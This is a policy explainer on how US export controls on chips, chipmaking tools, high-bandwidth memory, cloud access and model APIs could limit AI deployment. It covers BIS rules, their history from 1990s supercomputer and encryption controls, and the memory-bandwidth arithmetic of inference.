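# Export controls on cloud computing, model access, chipmaking and power supply as limits on AI deployment

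## What running AI requires and how export controls work

Export controls are laws that require a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or know-how to other countries. Governments wrote most of them for weapons and for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also used them to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence, mainly by restricting the chips that train the largest models. Running a model each time someone uses it also takes chips, memory, buildings and electricity, which a government could try to withhold too.

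### Training and inference

Training produces a model. A developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and a computer nudges those numbers until the network predicts the data well. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Inference is the computation a trained model performs each time it answers or acts. Deployment means using the model in this way.

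Inference takes up much of AI companies' computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power in 2025 for inference and half for research and development. Most of the research half goes to experiments. Epoch AI found that the final training run accounted for only a small share of research spending on compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

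Lawmakers have nonetheless based their AI thresholds on training. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither attaches any duty to inference. The omission matters because a developer can use less computation in training and more at inference, by letting a smaller model reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. In Ansari's hypothetical case, a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses more computation at inference.

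Monitoring software can currently distinguish training from inference by the pattern of computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this may get harder as the two become more alike. A rule that let customers run models on a chip but not train them would depend on that distinction. Withholding the chip avoids the problem because it prevents both uses.

### The path of a single request

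When someone types a question into an AI assistant on a phone, the phone does very little of the computing. It sends the text over the internet to the developer's application programming interface (API), through which outside users and programs reach the model. API access means using a model this way while the weights stay on the provider's computers. It is also the first thing a government could withhold, by ordering the provider to refuse service to some users.

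The gateway leads to a data centre. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) describes how Google processes a prompt for its Gemini assistant. The prompt reaches the edge of Google's network, which routes it to an AI computer: one or more trays of accelerators (chips specialised for AI arithmetic) attached to a host tray with an ordinary processor and memory. Google owns its machines, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Epoch AI. A government could therefore also cut off access to rented computing power. It could cut off access to the weights too, since a customer who has them can run the model on any suitable machine without the API.

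An accelerator answers a prompt in two stages. In "prefill", the model processes the whole prompt at once. In "decode", it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, storing intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Each new token requires fetching the stored results and the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often limits decoding more than arithmetic speed does. This is why high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, matters so much for inference. Making processors and memory requires specialised equipment, which a government can control years before any chip is made.

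The last requirement is electricity. Accelerators take 50–70% of a data centre's power, according to figures in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026). Much of the rest goes to host processors, cooling, power conversion and idle machines kept ready for jumps in traffic. Elsworth and colleagues measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini text prompt, or 0.10 when counting mainly the active accelerators. These amounts are tiny, but OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, roughly what 1.5 million American homes use. Supplying a site on a similar scale takes transformers, switchgear and backup generators, and a government could restrict the export of those too.

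### One sale under the US rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls on dual-use goods. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 gives BIS its powers, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) contain its rules. To see how these rules apply, suppose a US distributor wants to sell a batch of Nvidia H200 chips, which can both train and run models, to a cloud company in Shanghai.

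The distributor first asks whether the EAR apply to the chips. Under BIS's *Part 734*, they apply to everything inside the United States, to US-origin items anywhere in the world, and to foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content. Under the foreign direct product rules, they also apply to some goods made in foreign factories with American technology. The rule for advanced chips covers a foreign-made chip, whatever its destination, if any equipment essential to making or testing it derives from listed US technology or software. A Taiwanese company fabricates Nvidia's H200, so without this rule it could ship the chips directly to Shanghai with far less US control.

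Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean a sale needs a licence. That depends on whether the chip is a controlled item, meaning one that BIS has put on its Commerce Control List, and on where it is going. For AI chips the listing turns mainly on total processing performance (TPP). BIS set out the formula in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

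A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for computing D = A × B + C. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The main threshold for control is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 150 MacTOPS on 16-bit numbers (2 × 150 × 16) or 300 MacTOPS on 8-bit numbers. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, with the factor of 2 already counted, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS can also add up the TPP of many chips, as it does in the November 2026 rule on remote computing, which sets a threshold of 12,000,000.

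The formula for TPP does not include memory. Since memory speed often limits decoding, TPP is a better guide to how well a chip trains models than to how well it runs them.

The destination matters because China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* takes the group's members from the State Department's embargo list, which also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is outside the group, so BIS names it separately in many rules.

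The distributor therefore needs a licence, which BIS would have presumptively denied until January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, a category that includes the H200. Among other conditions, the distributor must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample, and the buyer must screen the people who will use the chips remotely.

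If BIS agrees, the chips are shipped out of the country, which is the export. The controls still apply after that. If the Shanghai company later sends some of the chips to its subsidiary in Malaysia, that is a re-export, even though no American takes part. If it passes them to another firm in Shanghai, that is an in-country transfer. Either can require a new licence.

Sharing technology can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the United States. If a chip designer in California shows controlled design documents to an employee who is a Chinese citizen, BIS treats this "release" of technology as an export to China, called a "deemed export". The rule also covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that machines run.

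When a Chinese company rents H200s in someone else's data centre, nobody transfers chips or technology to it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote access to cloud-based software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS has two other instruments that can reach such cases indirectly.

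One is the end-use control, which requires a licence based on what an item will be used for. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence when an exporter has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that will supply significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. The requirement still applies to the shipment or transfer of the chips, although its target is the remote customer.

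The other is the is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell an individual company that particular transactions now need a licence. It can take effect without a public rule, and the Commerce Department used one in June 2026 to require licences for access to two of Anthropic's models. BIS can also issue general rules quickly, because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to propose them for comment first.

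### Five tests of a controllable resource

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why chips became the preferred target of export controls. Large clusters are easy to detect, a seller can physically keep a chip from a buyer, computing power is simple to measure, and a few companies dominate key steps of production. The paper contrasts this with trained models, which are much harder to keep from people. That is true of copies of the weights but less true of API access, where the model never leaves the provider's machines. Each resource in the chain therefore needs to be examined separately, mainly by asking five questions.

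Export controls are easier to enforce when there are few suppliers, because a government then has few companies to supervise and few allies to persuade. They are also easier to enforce when transfers are visible. A lithography machine fills a room and needs the maker's engineers to install it, whereas a smuggler can carry chips in a suitcase. A cloud company can see which account is using its machines, but not always who is behind the account. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that heavy inference may push users towards the cloud anyway, which would make identity checks there more useful.

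The resources needed to run AI differ in how easily a supplier can withdraw them later. A government that regrets allowing a chip sale can block the next shipment but cannot easily recover the chips already delivered. Access to a frontier model can disappear within days and without notice, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) warns countries that rely on American systems. Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, and the EAR generally exclude published information and software.

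A buyer that loses API access can usually turn to an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the best of these trail closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of one, the Chinese model Kimi K3, on a simulated company network where a full break-in took 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the break-in once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so a customer who lost ordinary API access would lose less cyber capability than those scores suggest.

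Finally, controls differ in how much they affect uses outside AI. Even a control limited to AI chips would affect many users besides the best-known AI laboratories. By Epoch AI's estimate, the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, from its November rule. Electrical equipment has a far wider range of uses, so controlling it would affect even more activity outside AI.

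Applied provisionally to six resources, the questions give these answers:

| Resource | Suppliers | Visibility of a transfer | Withdrawal later | Replacement | Non-AI use hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Few at the frontier | High for the provider; resellers can hide users | Within days | Easy, at some loss of capability | Very little |
| Cloud computing | A few giants, many smaller firms | Fairly high; shell companies can hide customers | At once | Moderate: another provider or owned chips | Some, even if limited to AI chips |
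| Chipmaking equipment | Very few for the most advanced tools | High | Partial, through parts and servicing | Very slow | Large: the tools make chips for many products |
| High-bandwidth memory | Very few | Moderate | None | Slow | Small |
| Inference chips | Few at the top, more below | Low to moderate | None without built-in locks | Moderate: weaker chips can run many models | Moderate |
| Electrical equipment | Many, including in China | High for large units, but the final use is unclear | Little | Easy for China, slower for others | Very large |

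No control in the table does well in every column. API access and cloud computing are easy to cut off because the supplier keeps control of them, but a determined customer can go elsewhere. Ansari rates none of twenty ways of governing inference as adequate against a highly capable state that runs models itself. Chipmaking equipment is very hard to replace, but controls on it are slow to take effect, since a country without new tools can go on using the chips and factories it has. Controls on electrical equipment look the weakest, at least against China.

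### Two aims

How much these weaknesses matter depends on a government's aim. One aim is to deny a capability to a rival state. A leaky control can serve this aim if it leaves the rival further behind than it would otherwise be. This aim is also compatible with rapid deployment at home. For example, the conditions on H200 sales to China require the distributor to show that American buyers will not wait any longer for their chips.

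The other aim is to slow the deployment of AI everywhere, on the view that it is spreading faster than anyone can make it safe. For this aim, only the total computing power available for AI worldwide matters. A chip that BIS keeps out of Shanghai can go to a data centre in Texas and process just as many requests there. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Controls early in the supply chain, on chipmaking equipment or memory, could in principle lower the total, but mostly by limiting production in the countries they target.

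Export law is poorly suited to this second aim. It governs what leaves the country, what foreigners do with those exports, and what foreign nationals learn inside the country. It does not cover an American company that serves American customers from American data centres. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, so a general slowdown would need domestic limits in both countries.

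## Controls on computers, encryption and remote computing before 2022

The United States limited exports of fast computers and encryption software long before it limited AI chips. From 2009 BIS also had to decide whether letting a foreigner use an American computer over the internet counted as an export. Supporters and opponents of AI controls now cite these episodes as precedents.

### Performance limits on computers

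Supercomputers were once fairly easy to control. Until the 1990s only a few existed and American firms had made almost all of them, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. Japan was the other main producer, and in 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports. They mainly wanted to keep the machines away from weapons programmes. A country that had already tested nuclear weapons, for example, could use a supercomputer to simulate explosions and carry out fewer real tests.

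The US rules set a limit on a computer's speed, and a sale above the limit needed a licence. The unit was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which an exporter calculated from the machine's design. In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The limit that applied to these countries rose seven times between 1994 and 2002:

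| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last limit was nearly a thousand times the first, largely because ordinary computers kept catching up with each limit. Most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, sellers would have needed a government license to export office PCs to civilian buyers in China.

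Buyers could also get round a limit on single machines by linking many cheap ones into a cluster. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, judged the system "ineffective" for this reason in *Export Controls* (2000). The tier 3 limit was then 28,000 MTOPS, but engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. But officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. The Defense Department concluded in 2001 that a cluster was not comparable to a purpose-built machine, while the State Department thought clusters had made effective control impossible.

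The government also struggled to keep track of the computers it allowed to be exported. Russia evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers into a nuclear weapons centre, and handed them over to a commercial computing centre only after two years of negotiation. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute in 1997. By January 2002 US officials still had more than 700 inspections to carry out in China, where the Chinese government decided when they could visit.

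A 1998 law required the president to justify each increase in the computer performance limit to Congress, addressing foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) sharply criticizes the justification for the increase to 190,000. The White House had predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, but when GAO contacted the ten companies expected to make them, only Unisys was doing so. The prediction came from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department did no formal study to check it. Defense officials admitted that they had based the limit on the market and on what they thought they could control, rather than on what the computers could do for a foreign military. Computers at or below the new limit met 98% of the Defense Department's own needs.

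Opponents of AI controls can cite GAO's finding that clusters had exceeded the limit, and supporters can reply that the government raised the limit too early, relying on claims from companies that wanted to sell. Both are right about the history. Better analysis could have prevented the premature increase, but clustering undermines any limit on single machines, however carefully officials choose it. The November 2026 rule on remote computing partly avoids this problem by adding up the performance of many chips.

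By 2001 MTOPS had few defenders, who argued that an imperfect measure was better than none. GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, wanted to drop it. The figure depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. In January 2001 President Clinton favoured ending the computer controls, but the 1998 law prevented this, and the House voted against repealing the relevant part in 2003.

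BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance" (APP):

APP = weight × trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second, added up over all the processors

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. BIS considered vector machines more valuable for national security and wanted to stop treating clusters of ordinary chips as equivalent to them. It set the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a vector supercomputer reached at about 0.83 trillion unweighted operations per second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion. BIS chose this limit partly because China had already built clusters of ordinary chips that ranked among the world's fastest computers.

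The limit kept rising under the new formula. By 2021 it stood at 29, and ordinary servers were approaching it again. That December, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on dual-use goods, agreed to raise it to 70. Its members expected the new limit to allow for "a few years' growth", according to BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).

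APP was also a poor measure for AI. The old MTOPS formula had counted operations on short numbers, which cheap PC chips performed in bulk for sound and video, so it could overstate a machine's scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. BIS fixed this in APP by counting only 64-bit operations. But AI chips mostly operate on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so BIS needed another measure, TPP, to control them.

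### Encryption and the Bernstein case

Until 1996 the State Department kept most encryption software on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, and generally let companies export only weak versions to ordinary customers. Exported software was commonly limited to 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, while Americans could buy software with 128-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in eight days, mostly using idle workstations.

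Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper describing it. The State Department told him he needed the same kind of licence as an arms dealer. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government could not make him ask permission to publish it. President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list the following year, but Commerce still required a licence to put such code on the internet, so the case continued.

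In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on a federal appeals panel agreed with Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The export licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no appeal to a court. The panel therefore held that the rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which US courts almost never accept. The judges kept the ruling narrow and did not hold that all software is expressive.

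The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government changed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. The new rules let companies export retail encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a one-time review, and let anyone post open encryption source code online after notifying the government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects source code. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it does, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

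Opponents of AI controls see the export controls on encryption as a failure. Strong encryption spread anyway, since programmers abroad could write it themselves, and American companies had to sell foreigners a worse product. In 2015 researchers found that the weak versions also put users in the United States at risk, because many browsers and websites still accepted the "export" keys of the 1990s and an attacker could trick them into using one. Zeitouni (2022) argues in *Milling the F/LOSS* that export controls were a poor fit for free and open-source software from the start.

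Supporters can answer that the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, where weak encryption was standard in many products for years. They can add that the government loosened the rules without abolishing them. Encryption software is still on the Commerce Control List, and exporting certain products to some foreign governments still requires a licence. The length of the delay is hard to estimate because nobody knows how quickly foreign companies would have adopted strong encryption without the controls.

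The comparison with AI is closest for open-weight models, which anyone can copy once they are online. Even for these models, the legal argument is weaker than Bernstein's, because nobody can read billions of weights to learn how a model works, as people do with source code.

The comparison mostly fails for a model that stays on the developer's servers. A customer using the API receives no code, so a government that cuts off the service does not stop anyone from publishing a program. The company or its customers might argue that the model's answers are speech, but Bernstein's case did not address that. Encryption controls failed because copies of a program worked forever, but this would not undermine a control on API access because the customer has no copy to run.

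### The advisory opinions on remote computing

An advisory opinion is a letter in which BIS tells a company how the rules apply to its business. BIS issued three on cloud computing, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, each addressing a different question.

The first request came from a company that asked BIS about renting out computing power. It explained that customers ran their own programs on pools of machines spread across the internet, and that the provider could not see what they were running. BIS answered in an opinion of January 2009 that this service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If a customer took data produced on the machines out of the country, the provider was not the exporter, because the customer got the main benefit. BIS also said that providers did not have to ask about a customer's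 nationality.

One of the company's questions was about the performance limits on computers. An exception in those rules let exporters ship some fast computers without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS had therefore already restricted remote access through a condition on exporting the computer. In 2009 BIS kept this condition for computers that a provider could identify individually, but dropped it for clouds that spread work over many machines, because nobody could tell which customer was using which computer. This practical reason would apply less to a provider that rents out identifiable AI chips.

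The 2011 opinion dealt with foreign employees who maintained a cloud company's network and might see controlled technical data that customers sometimes stored on its servers. Such access would normally count as a deemed export. BIS replied that the cloud company was not an exporter and so could not be making a deemed export. The lawyer Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that this gets the rule backwards, because a person who shows controlled technology to a foreigner becomes a deemed exporter by doing so, whether or not they export anything else. Burns also noted that BIS had left open whether the customers who stored the data were liable.

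The third question, in 2014, came from a company planning an online store where foreign customers would use programs on its servers without downloading them. It asked whether the 2009 answer still applied, and whether foreign governments could use encryption software this way without a licence, even though they would need one to receive a copy. BIS answered yes to both in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). The user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported and no licence is needed.

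Critics found this hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rules. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of someone abroad who uses Photoshop on an American server and can do everything they could do with a copy on their own computer. BIS's reasoning depends on whether anything crosses the border, not on whether the use is harmless. Someone who thinks remote access is dangerous can therefore accept all three opinions as readings of the law and still want to change it.

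Under the opinions, a cloud service could still fall under the rules in several ways. Sending controlled software to the customer is an export, which can happen unnoticed. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* warns that some cloud services load code into the memory of the user's computer to run faster. Manuals, instructions and consulting can be exports of technology if they are not publicly available. Treasury sanctions may forbid serving certain countries or people at all. Under a separate end-use control, Americans need a licence for any service they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. BIS confirmed in 2009 that this control applies to cloud computing.

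Even so, the opinions were valuable to the industry. A cloud company may have millions of customers who sign up online and run jobs on whichever machines are available. If each job were a potential export, the company would have to check every customer's nationality against the classification of every program and machine. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits the 2014 opinion with letting hosted software grow rapidly without this burden. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, told providers that the opinion completed the guidance on how they could serve foreign customers without export licences.

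In 2016 BIS also gave cloud companies' customers some protection. Under a new rule, sending unclassified technology or source code to a foreign server is not an export if it is encrypted end to end and is not deliberately stored in a D:5 country. An export happens only when someone gives a foreign person the means to read the material.

Over time, people began to describe the opinions more broadly than BIS had written them. An answer on AWS re:Post, Amazon's help forum for cloud customers, cites all three as establishing that cloud computing is not subject to the EAR. BIS had said this only about providing computing capacity, on the facts that one company described, and had warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. As Latham & Watkins point out, the letters were never meant as a complete set of rules for the cloud. They also gave a large industry little security, because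 BIS could rewrite the regulations they interpreted. BIS departed from its position in June 2026 for two AI models, then narrowed it in a rule that November.

An AI model offered through an API fits the 2014 opinion closely, since only the answer reaches the user. But BIS said in the same letter that such a service might still export technology. If a model answered a question with controlled, unpublished design details for a missile part, the answer could be an export even though the model was never transferred. The provider in the 2009 letter could not see what its customers were doing, but an AI company can usually read their prompts, so it would find it harder to deny knowing that one of them was working on a weapon.

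## Chipmaking equipment, memory and chips for running models, 2022 to 2026

The computer controls of the 1990s limited finished machines. From October 2022 BIS also restricted the equipment that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips. It designed its first AI rules mainly around training, but over the next four years it added controls on memory, contract chipmakers and a chip that Chinese companies were buying largely to run models.

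### Chips and the tools that make them

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it had a performance score of at least 4,800, on much the same scale as today's TPP, and a link to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. The link mattered because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly during training. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with a link of 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 needed no licence, and it ran models small enough to fit on one chip just as fast as the A100.

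BIS then learned that uncontrolled chips could train models nearly as well as controlled ones (BIS 2025). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the main control, which now covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a designer could avoid the control by splitting one large processor into several small ones, each under 4,800, and joining them later.

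The 2023 rule also covered sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports that BIS had to restate this because companies were unsure what remained in force after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS began its equipment controls in October 2022 with an end-use control, which required exporters to get a licence for any item under the EAR if they knew it would help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. Advanced chips meant logic chips (processors) of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and flash storage with at least 128 layers. Americans also needed a licence to support such a factory in person, and US toolmakers pulled their engineers out of the Chinese flash maker YMTC within days.

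An exporter often cannot know what a factory will do with a tool, since many of the same machines make older chips for cars. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) therefore put more of the tools themselves on the control list. The hardest tools to replace are extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all of them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also began requiring licences for some less advanced tools.

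Chinese chipmakers worked around the controls. In 2023 SMIC, China's largest foundry, made a 7-nanometre phone chip for Huawei on older ASML machines by exposing some layers several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Chinese buyers also stockpiled equipment, spending almost $50 billion in 2024, more than buyers in any other country, according to the industry association SEMI.

In December 2024 BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to its export controls, according to the law firm Cleary. It also claimed authority over more tools made abroad. In its guidance, BIS presumes that any given chip was made using an American tool, so a foreign machine containing a single chip can need a US licence if it is going to certain Chinese factories. Exporters in countries with equivalent controls are largely exempt.

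### High-bandwidth memory

The same December 2024 package, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), was the first to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a product. The control covers any stack with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of area. An HBM3 stack, the type in Nvidia's H100, delivers about 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7.4 per square millimetre. According to Cleary, BIS believed every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

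HBM is a promising target because only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in large volumes. However, the control applied only to separate HBM stacks. BIS judged a processor with HBM already attached by the processor's own performance, so a Chinese company could still buy HBM as part of a permitted Nvidia chip.

BIS also wanted to stop Chinese factories from making HBM. In December 2024 it replaced its 18-nanometre limit for DRAM with two tests, a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. It had taken these figures from an industry roadmap based on a theoretical model. Real 18-nanometre memory has larger cells, so the definition missed factories that BIS meant to cover. Six weeks later BIS changed the limits to 0.0026 and 0.20 and added a third test, more than 3,000 vertical connections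 through each chip, which is typical of memory built for stacking.

### How memory limits speed

Because the chip has to read the model's active weights from memory for each new token, a single user's speed has a ceiling:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Take a model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits, or one byte, each. The chip reads 70 gigabytes per token. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 (in its standard server version) a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most 48 tokens per second. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, has a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second and a ceiling of 57. The H20 is therefore about a fifth faster for one user, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's. (Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but this assumes that half the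 numbers are zeros the chip can skip. The ordinary figure is 1,979, against 296 for the H20.)

With one user, the arithmetic units sit idle most of the time. An operator can put them to use by generating tokens for many users at once, since one reading of the weights is enough for all of them. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion operations for this model. Counting only the weights, the H20 would reach its arithmetic limit at 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. Beyond about 295 users, the H100 could produce 6.7 times as many tokens in total as the H20.

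Each conversation also needs memory for the stored results of its earlier tokens. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, these take about 0.66 gigabytes for a 4,000-token conversation at 8 bits per value. The table gives the ceilings when such conversations fill all the available memory, and real systems fall short of them.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| One chip, one short conversation | 48 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s |
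| One chip, memory full | 15 users, about 630 tokens/s in total | 39 users, about 1,600 tokens/s in total |
| Eight chips, memory full | 870 users, about 36,000 tokens/s in total | 1,065 users, about 17,000 tokens/s in total |

A single H20 produces far more output than a single H100, because the model's weights leave little of the H100's memory for conversations. Eight H100s produce about twice as much as eight H20s, and the ratio approaches 6.7 as conversations get shorter. The H100 also processes prompts much faster, because that step depends on arithmetic speed. A prompt of 4,000 tokens takes at least 0.3 seconds on the H100, compared with 1.9 seconds on the H20.

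Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion out of 671 billion, so the chip has less to read for one user. But all the weights have to fit in memory. At 8 bits each, they need 671 gigabytes, which fits on eight H20s (768 gigabytes) but not on eight H100s (640 gigabytes).

A limit on TPP therefore restricts training, prompt processing and large-scale services much more than it restricts a few users running a large model. A government that wants to limit inference also has to limit memory bandwidth and capacity.

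### Checks on foundries and chip packagers

Performance limits are also hard to apply at a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Its contract may forbid it to examine the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The customer can then send the silicon to a separate packaging company, which may combine several pieces into one powerful product. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. TSMC cut off Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered matching chips. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

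BIS had warned foundries in 2023 to be suspicious of orders for products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but later found that smaller chips could exceed its limits too. In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packager must now presume that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer is a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome this presumption in three ways:

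- The designer is on BIS's approved list, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Designers from Taiwan and many allied countries also qualify for now if they give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. BIS (2026) moved their deadline to apply for full approval from April to 31 December 2026.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
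- One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the same thing.

For products without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A foundry can work out the transistor count without seeing the design by multiplying the silicon's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors take up 300 square millimetres. The count covers everything in the package, so splitting a processor into pieces does not lower it.

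A Chinese company could still set up a firm in Southeast Asia and order chips just under the limit. BIS's November 2026 rule addresses this by removing some of the exemptions, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper ETNews, designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, can no longer use transistor counts to qualify for an exemption. They can use only the route for approved designers.

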